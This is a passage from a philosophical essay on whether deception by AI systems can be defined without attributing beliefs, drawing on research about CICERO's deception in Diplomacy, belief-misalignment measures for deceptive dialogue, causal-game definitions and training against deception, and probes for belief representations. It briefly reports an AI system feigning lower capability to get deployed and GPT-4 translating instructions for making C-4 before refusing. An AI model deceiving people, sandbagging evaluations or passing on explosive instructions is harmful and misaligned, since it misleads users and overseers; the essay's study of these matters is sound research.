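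Even a ban limited to credences would forbid much honest speech if it used Krauss's requirement alone. Suppose a forecaster who is 90 per cent confident of rain says that it will rain, and a listener's confidence rises from 85 to 99 per cent. By the forecaster's own estimate, the listener is now slightly further from the right level of confidence. Hardly anyone would call this deception. The forecaster could have said "probably", but a rule that required people to always state their exact confidence would make conversation tiresome. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, finds a related fault in Skyrms's theory, which classifies some fully cooperative communication as deceptive.

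Encouragement is a harder case. Tarsney observes that we expect a teacher to tell a student "I am confident that you can master this material", even if the teacher isn't. We also expect advertisers to show their products in the best light. People tolerate these mild forms of deception because they expect them and can allow for them, and because no human persuader is vastly cleverer than everyone else. Tarsney argues that neither reason applies well to AI systems, which could tailor messages to millions of people at once, and therefore favours stricter standards for AI.

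Stricter standards can still allow encouragement. Suppose the student has a 0.4 chance of passing and knows it. If the teacher's remark raises the student's credence to 0.7 and changes nothing else, it misleads the student. But if the extra confidence makes the student work harder, and this raises the chance of passing to 0.7, the new credence is correct. A ban should therefore compare people's credences with the facts after the message, including any changes the message causes.

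This defence isn't available to the agent that mentioned the driveway, because no encouragement could give the house a garage. It also doesn't help with the artist's impression, which didn't change the buyer's credence. Many people would call that picture manipulative rather than deceptive. If they are right, it may be more sensible to write a separate rule against manipulation than to stretch "deception" to cover every picture that makes a house look inviting.

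## Can deception be defined by its effects?

Many AI researchers define deception by how a system's behaviour affects people, so that they don't have to say whether the system has beliefs. But the effect is nearly always a false belief in the target, and eliminativists would object to attributing beliefs to people just as much as to AI systems.

### Three definitions that set the machine's mind aside

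*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". The word "systematically" excludes accidents, and the other outcome might be winning a game or pleasing a user. One of the paper's examples is CICERO, Meta's system for playing Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Park and colleagues can call this deception without deciding whether CICERO believed anything.

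They also write that false beliefs caused by AI systems are "easily observed". Strictly, we observe only what the players said and where they moved their fleets. We need folk psychology to infer from this that a player had a false belief about France's plans.

Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, starts with a minimal condition. A system can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others, or keep them from gaining true ones, and does so because this helps it achieve its goals. A system has goals in this sense as long as describing it that way helps people predict what it does. Systems that meet the condition differ in five respects: skill, learning, inclination to deceive, awareness of their situation, and how explicitly they represent what they are doing.

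Dung's condition relies more on the target's belief than Park's definition does, because the false belief also helps to explain the system's behaviour. In the garage case, the agent mentions the driveway because a buyer who thinks there is a garage is more likely to sign.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in another survey called *AI Deception*, adapt a theory that biologists use for animal signals. At some time, a signaller sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and then acts. The signal is deceptive if

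1. the action benefits the signaller, or could do so;
2. the action is a rational response for someone with that belief; and
3. the belief does not match what the signaller believes.

The garage case fits if the agent counts as having beliefs. The remark is the signal, the buyer believes that there is a garage, and the signature benefits the seller. But the third condition depends on what the signaller believes, which is awkward in a definition meant to avoid questions about the machine's mind. That condition also means that a signal can be deceptive even if the receiver ends up believing something true. For longer interactions, Chen and colleagues use a different standard, "sustained deception", which occurs when the receiver's beliefs keep departing from the truth in a way that benefits the signaller. Both standards require the receiver to have beliefs.

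### Replacing the target's belief with behaviour

An eliminativist might suggest describing the target only by their behaviour, as these researchers describe the machine. The simplest way is to delete the mention of belief from the definition. Dung's condition would then cover any system that influences people because their response furthers its goals. That describes all successful persuasion, including an honest seller who lowers the price. A buyer's signature isn't true or false, so a definition that mentions only the signature can't distinguish misleading the buyer from giving them a good reason to buy.

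Park and colleagues mention a better substitute when they discuss whether AI systems might have beliefs. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. The buyer's false belief then becomes a disposition to act in ways that would work out well if the house had a garage.

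But a single action would work out well in many different circumstances. Signing the contract would suit a buyer if there were a garage, if street parking were plentiful, or if the buyer had no car. To tell which of these the buyer believes, we need to know what the buyer wants and what else the buyer believes. Stalnaker's account mentions both, so it isn't purely behavioural.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. They point out that we are often unsure about both the beliefs and the desires of language models, so we can infer very little from their actions alone. House buyers' beliefs are easier to infer, since we know roughly what they want. Even then, several accounts of someone's beliefs may predict the same behaviour, and, as Dennett argued about Ella, there may be no fact about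 which is right.

### Measuring the belief with a language model

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, still refer to the target's belief and try to measure it. They had language models talk to each other in four tasks. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and see a house. The seller knows whether the house is big, whether it is in a quiet neighbourhood, and whether it has a garage, a basement and a backyard. The seller can tell the truth about each feature, lie about it or leave it out. The other tasks involved nutrition advice, raising money for a charity, and dividing up some books, hats and balls.

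Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is

(‖*φ* − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖*φ* − *b*₀‖) / *n*.

Here *φ* lists the true features as ones and zeros, *b*₀ lists the buyer's beliefs before the seller speaks, and *b*ₙ lists them after the seller's *n* remarks. The bars add up the differences between the two lists. A positive score means the buyer ended up further from the truth.

In one of their examples, the house is big, quiet and has a backyard, but has no garage or basement, so *φ* is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). The buyer starts out believing it has all five features, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and is wrong about two. The seller answers honestly, and after three rounds the buyer is right about all five. The score is (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67.

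To compare this measure with four others, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener ends up | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change, in either direction | 0.738 |
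| Deception count | The share of remarks that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | The share of remarks that a judge model calls false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A judge model's average rating of the remarks, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

With so few dialogues, some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, both measures that track the listener's beliefs did better than the three based only on the speaker's words, which is some evidence that people judge deception partly by what the target ends up believing. But deceptive regret wrongly gives the honest seller in the example a high score, because the seller changed the buyer's mind a lot.

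The study reports deception in about 26 per cent of turns across eight models when nobody had told them to deceive. That figure matches the average deception count for the four tasks, so it seems to reflect a judge model's assessments of the speakers' remarks, not changes in the listeners' beliefs.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to cause less belief misalignment when selling houses. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a version of the same model that Meta had trained to follow instructions, a reduction of 77.6 per cent. It was also less successful at the task, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53. Raw misalignment scores on this task mostly run from −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. A rescaled score of zero therefore doesn't mean there was no deception, and the percentage reduction isn't the share of deceptions that disappeared.

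### Whose beliefs did they measure?

The buyer in these dialogues was a language model, so no human was deceived. The researchers estimated the buyer's beliefs by giving a language model the conversation and asking for its "best guess".

This goes badly wrong in one of the study's own examples. A charity worker avoids mentioning the charity's weaknesses and talks almost entirely about its plan for a community kitchen in Kenya. The judge model finds no deceptive remarks, but belief misalignment is 0.25. The researchers count this as a success for their measure because, they say, the worker led the donor to believe, wrongly, that the charity had already helped 100 children.

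According to the estimates, however, the donor already believed this before the worker said anything. The score is positive because of two other changes. By the end, the donor supposedly believes that the charity has high administrative costs, which the worker never mentioned, and no longer believes that it plans a kitchen in Kenya, which the worker talked about throughout. The measure matches human judgement here, but apparently by coincidence.

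The study also excludes the kind of deception in the garage case. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that a true remark can mislead a buyer who thinks two features go together. For example, a buyer who hears that a house has many bathrooms may assume it has many bedrooms. The researchers left out such connections because human raters would find them hard to judge reliably. The estimates in their examples are also all ones and zeros, so a remark that raised a buyer's credence in a garage from 0.2 to 0.45 might not register.

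Better models may produce fewer of these faulty estimates, but training raises a more lasting worry. A seller rewarded for lowering another model's estimate of the buyer's errors could learn to influence the estimate without making the buyer better informed. The measure also doesn't answer the eliminativist, because it relies on asking the estimating model what the buyer believes.

### Mistakes and coin flips

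Definitions based on effects also have trouble distinguishing deception from error. Thormann gives the example of Mary, whose phone shows that it is Tuesday when it is Monday. She tells John to hurry or they will be late for Tuesday's seminar. John laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. Mary hates being belittled, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday.

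Mary has made a mistake, and hardly anyone would say that she deceived John. But she caused a false belief because it would stop him mocking her, so she satisfies Dung's condition. She also satisfies Tarsney's definition, on which a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would believe if they were well informed.

Thormann describes a similar case with a language model. There is no seahorse emoji, but suppose a model has learned from internet forums that there is one. A user asks for a source, and the model links to a forum post, which convinces the user. If the model's goal is to get good feedback, and convincing people helps with that, the model satisfies Dung's condition too. Thormann acknowledges that Dung proposed a minimal condition, not a full definition of deception, and that Dung agrees a system's own beliefs matter more if it has any.

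Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program with no goals that flips two coins. The first decides whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the second whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the result is "I will trade on insider information. I will not admit this to the user." A researcher who looked only at the result would count the program as deceitful a quarter of the time, although nothing in it favours misleading anyone. If each coin came up the deceptive way nine times in ten, the figure would rise to 81 per cent without the program being any more deceitful.

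The coin example is a good objection to counting deceptive-looking outputs, but it doesn't refute Park's definition, because a pair of coins isn't pursuing any outcome. Shkolnikov accepts that the definition is useful for classifying risks, but objects only to using it to explain why a system produced a particular output.

Chen and colleagues suggest three signs that a falsehood is strategic. It becomes more likely as its benefit to the system grows, it recurs reliably in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. The coin-flipping program lacks the first sign. The seahorse case is harder, because the model would repeat its mistake reliably and people would go on believing it. The first sign might not help either, if the model produced its link mainly for doubtful users, whose good feedback was most at risk.

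Shkolnikov's own test compares falsehoods that benefit a system with falsehoods that don't. A system that has traded on insider information gains by denying it, but one that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If a system favours only the beneficial falsehood, that is evidence that the benefit helps to explain the falsehood. The evidence is stronger if the system's preference depends on what the other party already knows. In experiments on two families of language models, Shkolnikov found that changing what the recipient knew could change how strongly a model favoured a deceptive answer.

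An inspector could test the agent in the garage case the same way, by telling it that the buyer has already seen the floor plan. If the agent then stops mentioning the driveway, the remark probably depended on the buyer not knowing there was no garage. So this test of the deceiver also relies on describing what the target knows.

### Tables and thermostats

Thormann's solution is to give the machine something like beliefs and desires, but to require so little of them that few people would object. A system has *generalised beliefs* and *generalised desires* if it meets two conditions:

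1. A belief-like state about *p* and a desire-like state about *q* together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is the case.
2. The two kinds of state can vary separately, and changing either one can change the behaviour.

"Function" has the same historical sense as in teleosemantics, but also covers what a designer intended.

A table does not qualify because it fails the second condition. Its designer gave it four legs so that it would be stable and people could sit at it, so one could say, though not seriously, that it believes four legs are stable and wants people to sit at it. But it could not remove a leg if it wanted people to sit elsewhere.

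A thermostat qualifies, though its generalised beliefs and desires can only be about temperature. If it registers 17 degrees and its target is 20, it turns the heating on. If it registers 22 with the same target, or 17 with a target of 15, it turns the heating off. The reading and the target vary separately, and the thermostat's behaviour depends on both.

On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives a target if it causes the target to have a false generalised belief, has the opposite generalised belief itself, and behaves this way because it has a generalised desire for the target to be wrong and a generalised belief that the behaviour will make the target wrong. The seahorse model is not a strategic deceiver, because it has the same false belief as the user. A thermostat can't be one either, because it has no states about what anyone else believes.

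The definition may not cover the agent in the garage case, which calculates only how likely the buyer is to sign. If none of its states has the function of tracking what the buyer takes to be true, it has no generalised desire for the buyer to be wrong, however reliably its messages mislead people. Dung's condition would still cover it, since the remark works by giving the buyer a false belief. A ban meant to protect buyers from such an agent would do better to use Dung's condition, even though it would sometimes cover honest mistakes too.

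### A thinner kind of belief for the buyer

Thormann applies generalised beliefs to the target as well, so that the definition can cover one machine deceiving another. Thormann suggests that we can use ordinary beliefs instead when the target is human, but someone who doubts that people have ordinary beliefs has a reason to keep the generalised ones.

The buyer seems to meet both conditions. The state the remark produced leads a buyer who wants covered parking to sign, and it would lead one who wanted a workshop to measure the walls for a bench. If the agent had said there was no garage, the resulting state would have led the first buyer to offer less or look elsewhere. The brain need not contain anything like a sentence for this to hold, but what the buyer takes to be true must vary separately from what the buyer wants. The conditions could therefore fail if the brain really merges belief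 and desire into a single prediction.

Limiting the ban to people would exclude thermostats, but not the similar system in the brain that regulates body temperature by comparing signals from the body with a target. Menthol makes the skin feel cooler than it is. If that counts as giving someone a false generalised belief, the ban would forbid offering them a mint. To avoid this, the ban's writers would have to add that a generalised belief must guide a person's choices in many different situations, and each such addition makes the thin notion more like ordinary belief.

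The definition also still mentions propositions, since it requires behaviour that works if *p* is the case. Some eliminativists could accept this. Churchland compared the propositions in folk psychology to the numbers in physics, and here they only label the circumstances in which a state leads to success. But an eliminativist who thinks a mature science would also give up truth and falsity couldn't accept even this use of propositions.

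The second condition suggests how an agent without the concept of belief might obey the ban. Suppose that a neighbour offers to rent the buyer a garage cheaply. A buyer who wants covered parking and takes the house to have a garage will probably refuse, while one who knows that it has none may well accept. The agent can already predict such responses from its estimate *s* of the buyer's brain. Before it sent a message *m*, it could calculate

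P(accepts the neighbour's offer | *s*, *m*).

Suppose the agent predicts that the buyer would agree to rent a neighbour's garage with probability 0.1 after the remark about the driveway and 0.6 after being told "there is no garage". The low figure suggests that the remark would leave the buyer acting as though the house had a garage. One such prediction isn't enough, since the buyer might refuse because they dislike the neighbour or can't afford the rent. The agent would also need to predict whether the buyer would ask for a garage key or look surprised on moving day. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) develops the related idea of inferring a target's beliefs from how the target acts.

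A list like this doesn't contain the word "belief", but only someone who understood beliefs could write it. The neighbour's offer is a good test only because it separates buyers who think there is a garage from those who don't. The list would also cover only garages, so we would need another list for an agent that misled the buyer about the roof.

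## Can a causal model say when someone holds a false belief?

Some computer scientists use a general test for belief: someone believes a proposition if they act as though they had seen that it was true, and would act differently if they had seen that it was false. Many eliminativists could accept this test because it refers to observations and actions, not inner states. But it can count someone who has only taken a sensible risk as holding a false belief, and it can miss the harm when a message leaves a buyer unsure.

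### The war game

The test belongs to a framework called *structural causal games*, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) set out. A structural causal game is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. Chance variables represent facts that none of the agents control, decision variables represent what each agent does, and utility variables represent the agents' payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it chooses. Every other arrow shows that one variable affects another. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing, given what it sees.

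*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the framework with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows its own strength and either defends its position or retreats. A target sees this move, but not the signaller's strength, and then decides whether to attack.

The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise gets nothing. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

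Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. An honest signaller defends when it is strong and retreats when it is weak, but it could also defend every time.

| | Honest policy | Always defend |
|---|---|---|
| Signaller's payoff when strong | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Signaller's payoff when weak | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Signaller's average payoff | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 |
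| Target's average payoff | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The signaller does better by always defending. The target then learns nothing from seeing a defence, but it still does best to leave defenders alone, because attacking them would yield only 0.1 on average. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

### Belief, intention and deception in the game

Sahbane and colleagues take their definitions from earlier work by Ward and others. An agent believes a proposition if

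1. it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true; and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

Suppose the signaller is weak but defends. The target does not attack, which is also what it would do if it had seen that the signaller was strong. If it had seen that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. So the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

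The agent in the garage case could apply a version of this test without the concept of belief. Suppose the buyer would sign with probability 0.8 after seeing a garage and 0.4 after seeing that there wasn't one. After hearing the remark about the driveway, the buyer would sign with probability 0.7, three-quarters of the way from 0.4 to 0.8. The agent can calculate all three probabilities from its estimate *s* of the buyer's brain. To check whether a message would mislead the buyer about the roof, the agent only has to replace the observations of the garage with observations of the roof.

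The definition of intention also depends on what an agent would do if things were different. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. In the war game, if the target were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn the signaller 3 points, more than the 2.9 it gets by always defending. So a signaller that always defends intends to prevent an attack.

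More exactly, the signaller intends this only when it is weak. A strong signaller avoids attack under either policy, so guaranteeing that a weak one also avoids attack is enough to make honesty worth 3 points.

A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if

1. the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target falsely believes the proposition; and
3. the signaller does not believe it.

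Unlike the traditional definition, this one does not require the signaller to intend the false belief, or even to cause it. The signaller must intend the target's decision. Suppose the buyer already thinks there is a garage, and the agent gets the buyer to sign by praising the view. If the buyer would not have signed after seeing that there was no garage, the agent has deceived the buyer by this definition, even though it never mentioned the garage.

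Sahbane and colleagues make a slip in applying the third condition to the war game. They write that the signaller does not believe it is weak, but the proposition in question is that it is strong, so the condition requires that it does not believe it is *strong*. The signaller does meet this condition. It defends regardless of what it sees, so by the definition it has no belief about its strength, even though it can see that it is weak.

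For the same reason, the definition can count an honest mistake as deception. Suppose an error in the plans has convinced a human seller that a house has a garage. She mentions the wide driveway to the buyer, as she does to every buyer. She would have mentioned it even if she had seen that there was no garage, so by the definition she does not believe there is one. If she mentioned it to get the buyer to sign, and the buyer now acts as though there is a garage, she counts as having deceived the buyer.

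### A false belief with a credence of 0.9

The definition has a more serious problem on the target's side. Before the signaller moves, the target's credence that the signaller is strong should be 0.9. Seeing a defence should not change it, because both types defend. This credence is well calibrated, since nine in ten defenders are strong, yet the definition gives the target a false belief whenever the signaller is weak. Similarly, someone who leaves their umbrella at home because the chance of rain is only 10 per cent would have a false belief every time it rained.

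The signaller did not create this belief, since the target would also have left the signaller alone if it had seen no move. The signal isn't misleading by Skyrms's test either, because it doesn't raise the target's credence in anything false. But the target has lost a chance to learn, because an honest signaller would have revealed its weakness by retreating. That information is worth 0.1 points a game to the target. Chisholm and Feehan count preventing someone from learning as deception, though Mahon doubts that it is.

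Fireflies that have adapted to mimics raise the same problem. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis propose an account of what signals mean under which mimics do mislead the animals that respond to them. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether a signal is still deceptive once its receivers have allowed for the chance that it is false.

A ban could reasonably forbid the weak signaller's defence in some settings because the defence conceals something the target is entitled to know, but armies don't usually owe each other that information.

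The definition also makes belief depend on what is at stake. Suppose attacking a weak signaller is worth 10 points instead of 1, and both types still defend. Attacking defenders now earns the target 1.0 on average, while leaving them alone earns 0.9. A target that attacks therefore counts as believing the signaller is weak, though its credence in this is only 0.1.

Under the definition, people may have no belief at all when they can adjust their actions to their confidence. The buyer whose credence in a garage rises from 0.2 to 0.45 will pay 13,500 dollars extra for the house. A buyer who had seen a garage would pay 30,000 extra, and one who had seen that there was none would pay nothing extra. The uncertain buyer acts like neither of them, so by the definition the agent has not deceived that buyer, even though the remark raised the price.

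### Training a signaller not to deceive

In 2023, Sahbane and colleagues used the definitions to test two training methods. In one, called *path-specific objectives*, they removed the arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision, so that the signaller learned as though it could not influence the target. In the war game, the only incentive left was the point for making the move that suited its type, so the signaller learned the honest policy.

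The other method, *shielding*, starts with a policy that the trainers know is safe and replaces it with a higher-scoring one only if a check of every possible situation finds no deception. Shielding also produced the honest policy in the war game.

A second game showed the difference between the methods. The signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and reports a number to the target, which bets on what the signaller saw. The signaller usually gains if the bet is right. But one time in ten, it gains more if the target bets on the next number up, counting 0 as the number after 2. Without a safeguard, the signaller learned to give false reports in those cases. These reports are misleading by Skyrms's test too, because they raise the target's credence in a false number from 1/3 to 0.9.

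Shielding again produced the best honest policy. The signaller trained with path-specific objectives learned nothing useful, because influencing the target was its only way to earn points. An agent trained this way to sell houses would have the same problem, since removing its influence on buyers prevents honest persuasion as well as deception.

These were very small games, with one decision per side and a target whose policy never changed. Checking every possible situation would be impractical in a realistic setting. Researchers have since tried other methods on language models, and according to Starace and colleagues, one kind of training reduced scheming without eliminating it. They also found that seven of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. The causal definition at least lets researchers work out exactly where it goes wrong.

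### What actions leave open

No test based on action can identify a belief that makes no difference to what someone does. If the buyer has no car and would sign with or without a garage, we can't infer from the signature whether they think there is one. An engineer could add other decisions to the diagram, such as whether the buyer asks for a garage key. But a false belief may not affect any decision for years, such as until the buyer tries to sell the house.

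Different beliefs can also lead to the same action. In the carport case, the buyer's signature is consistent with believing either that there is a garage or that there is covered parking. The definition may allow the engineer to ascribe both beliefs, in which case whether the agent has deceived the buyer depends on which proposition the engineer chooses to check.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a general result of this kind. In one of their examples, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Two causal models that the system might be using both fit everything an observer has seen, including success rates of 40 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B.

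Now suppose that some patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. The two models give different predictions:

| Model the system might be using | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Treatment it would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| Model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

The system's past behaviour can't show which model the system is using, or therefore which treatment it would choose for these patients. An inspector who inferred a buyer's beliefs from a few ordinary choices would have the same problem when the buyer faced a new situation.

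Inferring beliefs is even harder if we make no assumptions about what someone wants. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that any pattern of behaviour can then be explained without beliefs. For example, the buyer might just like signing contracts after reading about driveways. To exclude such explanations, they assume that how much an agent values an outcome depends only on the agent's action and the facts, not on the evidence it has seen.

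More varied observations can help. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep succeeding when their surroundings change in many different ways. According to the theorem, an observer who knows what such an agent wants can work out its causal model from its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly argues that any agent flexible enough to achieve a wide range of goals must have a model of the world, which an observer can recover from its behaviour with limited error. Nobody could put a real house buyer through so many situations, though an agent with a detailed model of the buyer's brain might simulate them.

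### Using many decisions instead of one

Researchers can test language models more thoroughly than people. Asking people what they believe can change what they do next, but researchers can start a new conversation with a model for each question.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 judgements and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether one number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a model's other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time.

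Weaker models were much less predictable. When the researchers described a decision as a bet, these models often needed a higher probability before acting, even when the payoffs were equivalent. An inspector who saw only the bets would have underestimated the models' confidence.

This approach suits a ban on deception better than the definition in the war game, because it estimates a degree of confidence. If it worked for house buyers, it could detect a rise in a buyer's confidence from 0.2 to 0.45. But it still assumes that people act on the information they have.

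Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* that a language model often did not make the best move given what it appeared to believe. The model had to collect a key and reach a goal behind a locked door in a small grid. The researchers used its internal activity to estimate what it believed about where it was and whether it had the key, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each position. The *belief–action gap* is the value the model loses by not making the best move according to these estimates.

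The average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after the model reasoned about its move. But the estimates of its position became less precise, so the improvement did not seem to come from a clearer idea of where it was. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved towards it anyway. Anyone who judged by the move alone would have concluded that the model thought the way was clear.

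The size of the gap is uncertain. The model had four moves to choose from, and the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of its moves in new positions before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards. The three collisions are easier to interpret. People make similar mistakes, as Stich's factory worker Otto did when he saw the red light but failed to order an evacuation. A buyer might read that there is no garage and then sign without thinking about it. Anyone using a test based only on the signature could then wrongly blame the agent for deceiving the buyer.

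### Who draws the diagram?

An engineer has to choose the variables in a causal game and the proposition to check. Shielding, for example, checks for deception about only one specified proposition.

The engineer's diagram must also match the agent's own view of the situation. In an example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". By their behavioural test, this suggests that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4, since it stopped once the user said they already knew. But the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

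Testing for belief involves the same risk. Showing a buyer that there is no garage might also make them distrust the agent, and they might refuse to sign for that reason instead.

Ordinary causal games also assume that every agent knows what game it is playing. The target in the war game knows the payoffs and the proportion of strong signallers. A house buyer may be wrong about the game, for example by mistaking the seller's agent for a neutral adviser. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) therefore gives each agent its own diagram of the game, which can be wrong, and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams.

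In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly. The system wrongly thinks the human is looking for dangerous abilities and can't observe them directly. It pretends to be less capable than it is, expecting the human to deploy it, but the human sees the dishonesty and refuses.

This extension can represent buyers who misunderstand whom they are dealing with. But it assumes from the start that each agent has beliefs, represented as probabilities over possible games, instead of defining beliefs by what the agent does. An eliminativist who accepted the original definition because it used only observations and actions would not have that reason to accept this one.

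## Do systems that learn to predict people represent beliefs?

An agent that predicts house buyers from the states of their brains doesn't obviously need the concept of belief, but it might develop something similar as it learned. If it did, an engineer could tie a ban on deception to that part of its model. Researchers have looked for such parts in systems that predict the behavior of people, simulated agents or story characters, but they use the word "belief" for three different things.

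"Belief" sometimes means the predicting system's own uncertainty about a person. If a system is 70 per cent sure that a buyer is in a brain state that leads to a signature, the 70 per cent describes the system's uncertainty. It doesn't imply that the buyer has beliefs, just as a forecaster's uncertainty about a storm doesn't imply that the storm has beliefs.

People who say that a system represents beliefs sometimes mean that it represents what the person believes, which is what a ban on deception requires. A *belief-like variable* is a part of a predictive model that tracks how a person takes things to be, and altering it changes the behaviour the model predicts.

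Sometimes "belief" refers to a variable that a designer added to the system and gave that name. Its presence reflects the designer's assumptions, although how well the variable works may still be informative.

### How to recognise a belief-like variable

Suppose an engineer suspects that some part of the agent's model, *V*, tracks whether the buyer thinks there is a garage. The engineer could start with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. But networks contain information that they don't use, so the engineer would also have to alter *V* and see what happened. *V* would be a good candidate if it passed four checks:

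1. It follows the buyer's view of the house even when that view is wrong. It should change when the buyer reads the remark about the driveway, and change back if a neighbour tells the buyer the truth.
2. Altering it changes the agent's predictions about many different actions, such as asking for a garage key, measuring for shelves and refusing to rent the neighbour's garage.
3. Altering it doesn't change the agent's predictions about the house itself, such as what a surveyor will find.
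4. It can change while the agent's estimate of what the buyer wants stays the same.

None of the experiments below made all four checks on one system, but several made one or two.

### Agents in a maze

In the best-known test of whether children understand false beliefs, Sally leaves an object in one place and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A child who understands that Sally is mistaken will expect her to look in the original place. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a version of this test for a neural network called ToMnet.

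ToMnet was given data on simulated agents moving through small mazes, and its task was to predict what they would do. Its input included the whole maze, but each agent could see only the five-by-five block of cells around it. Each agent preferred one of four objects, but had to reach a star before collecting it. One time in ten, the objects changed places as the agent reached the star. If this happened out of the agent's sight, its next move was the same as if nothing had changed.

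ToMnet learned to predict that a swap within an agent's view would usually stop the agent from going back for its object, while a swap out of its sight would make much less difference. It also predicted that the agents would correct their course later. It made the same predictions about agents it had never seen, and it did so even when its training had included no swaps.

This last result from Rabinowitz and colleagues may have a simpler explanation. ToMnet may have learned that these agents respond to nearby things and ignore distant ones. It could then predict that a distant swap won't affect an agent's next move without tracking where the agent thinks its object is. The experiment shows that a network trained only on behaviour can predict mistaken behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the network contains a belief-like variable, because nobody altered its internal states to see how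 its predictions changed.

A second version of ToMnet could predict what the agents believed. The researchers first trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict these reports. The designers supplied the belief variables. The reports also played no part in choosing the agents' moves, so ToMnet was learning to predict what an agent would report about the maze.

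### Language models reading about mistaken people

Researchers have examined the internal states of language models much more closely. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories like one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees this happen in one version of the story but not in the other.

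They trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small language model. Attention heads carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads detected whether the pitcher really contained oat milk. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at detecting whether Noor thought it did, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

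The researchers then pushed the activity of the best heads in the direction that stood for "the character believes this, but it is false". They did the same with a second small model, DeepSeek-7B, and asked both models what characters believed and would do next. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly before and after the change.

| Model and question | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Both versions of the story correct |
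|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, beliefs | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.31 → 0.58 |
| Mistral, actions | 0.30 → 0.41 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.26 → 0.31 |
| DeepSeek, beliefs | 0.47 → 0.74 | 0.73 → 0.63 | 0.37 → 0.38 |
| DeepSeek, actions | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.31 → 0.39 |

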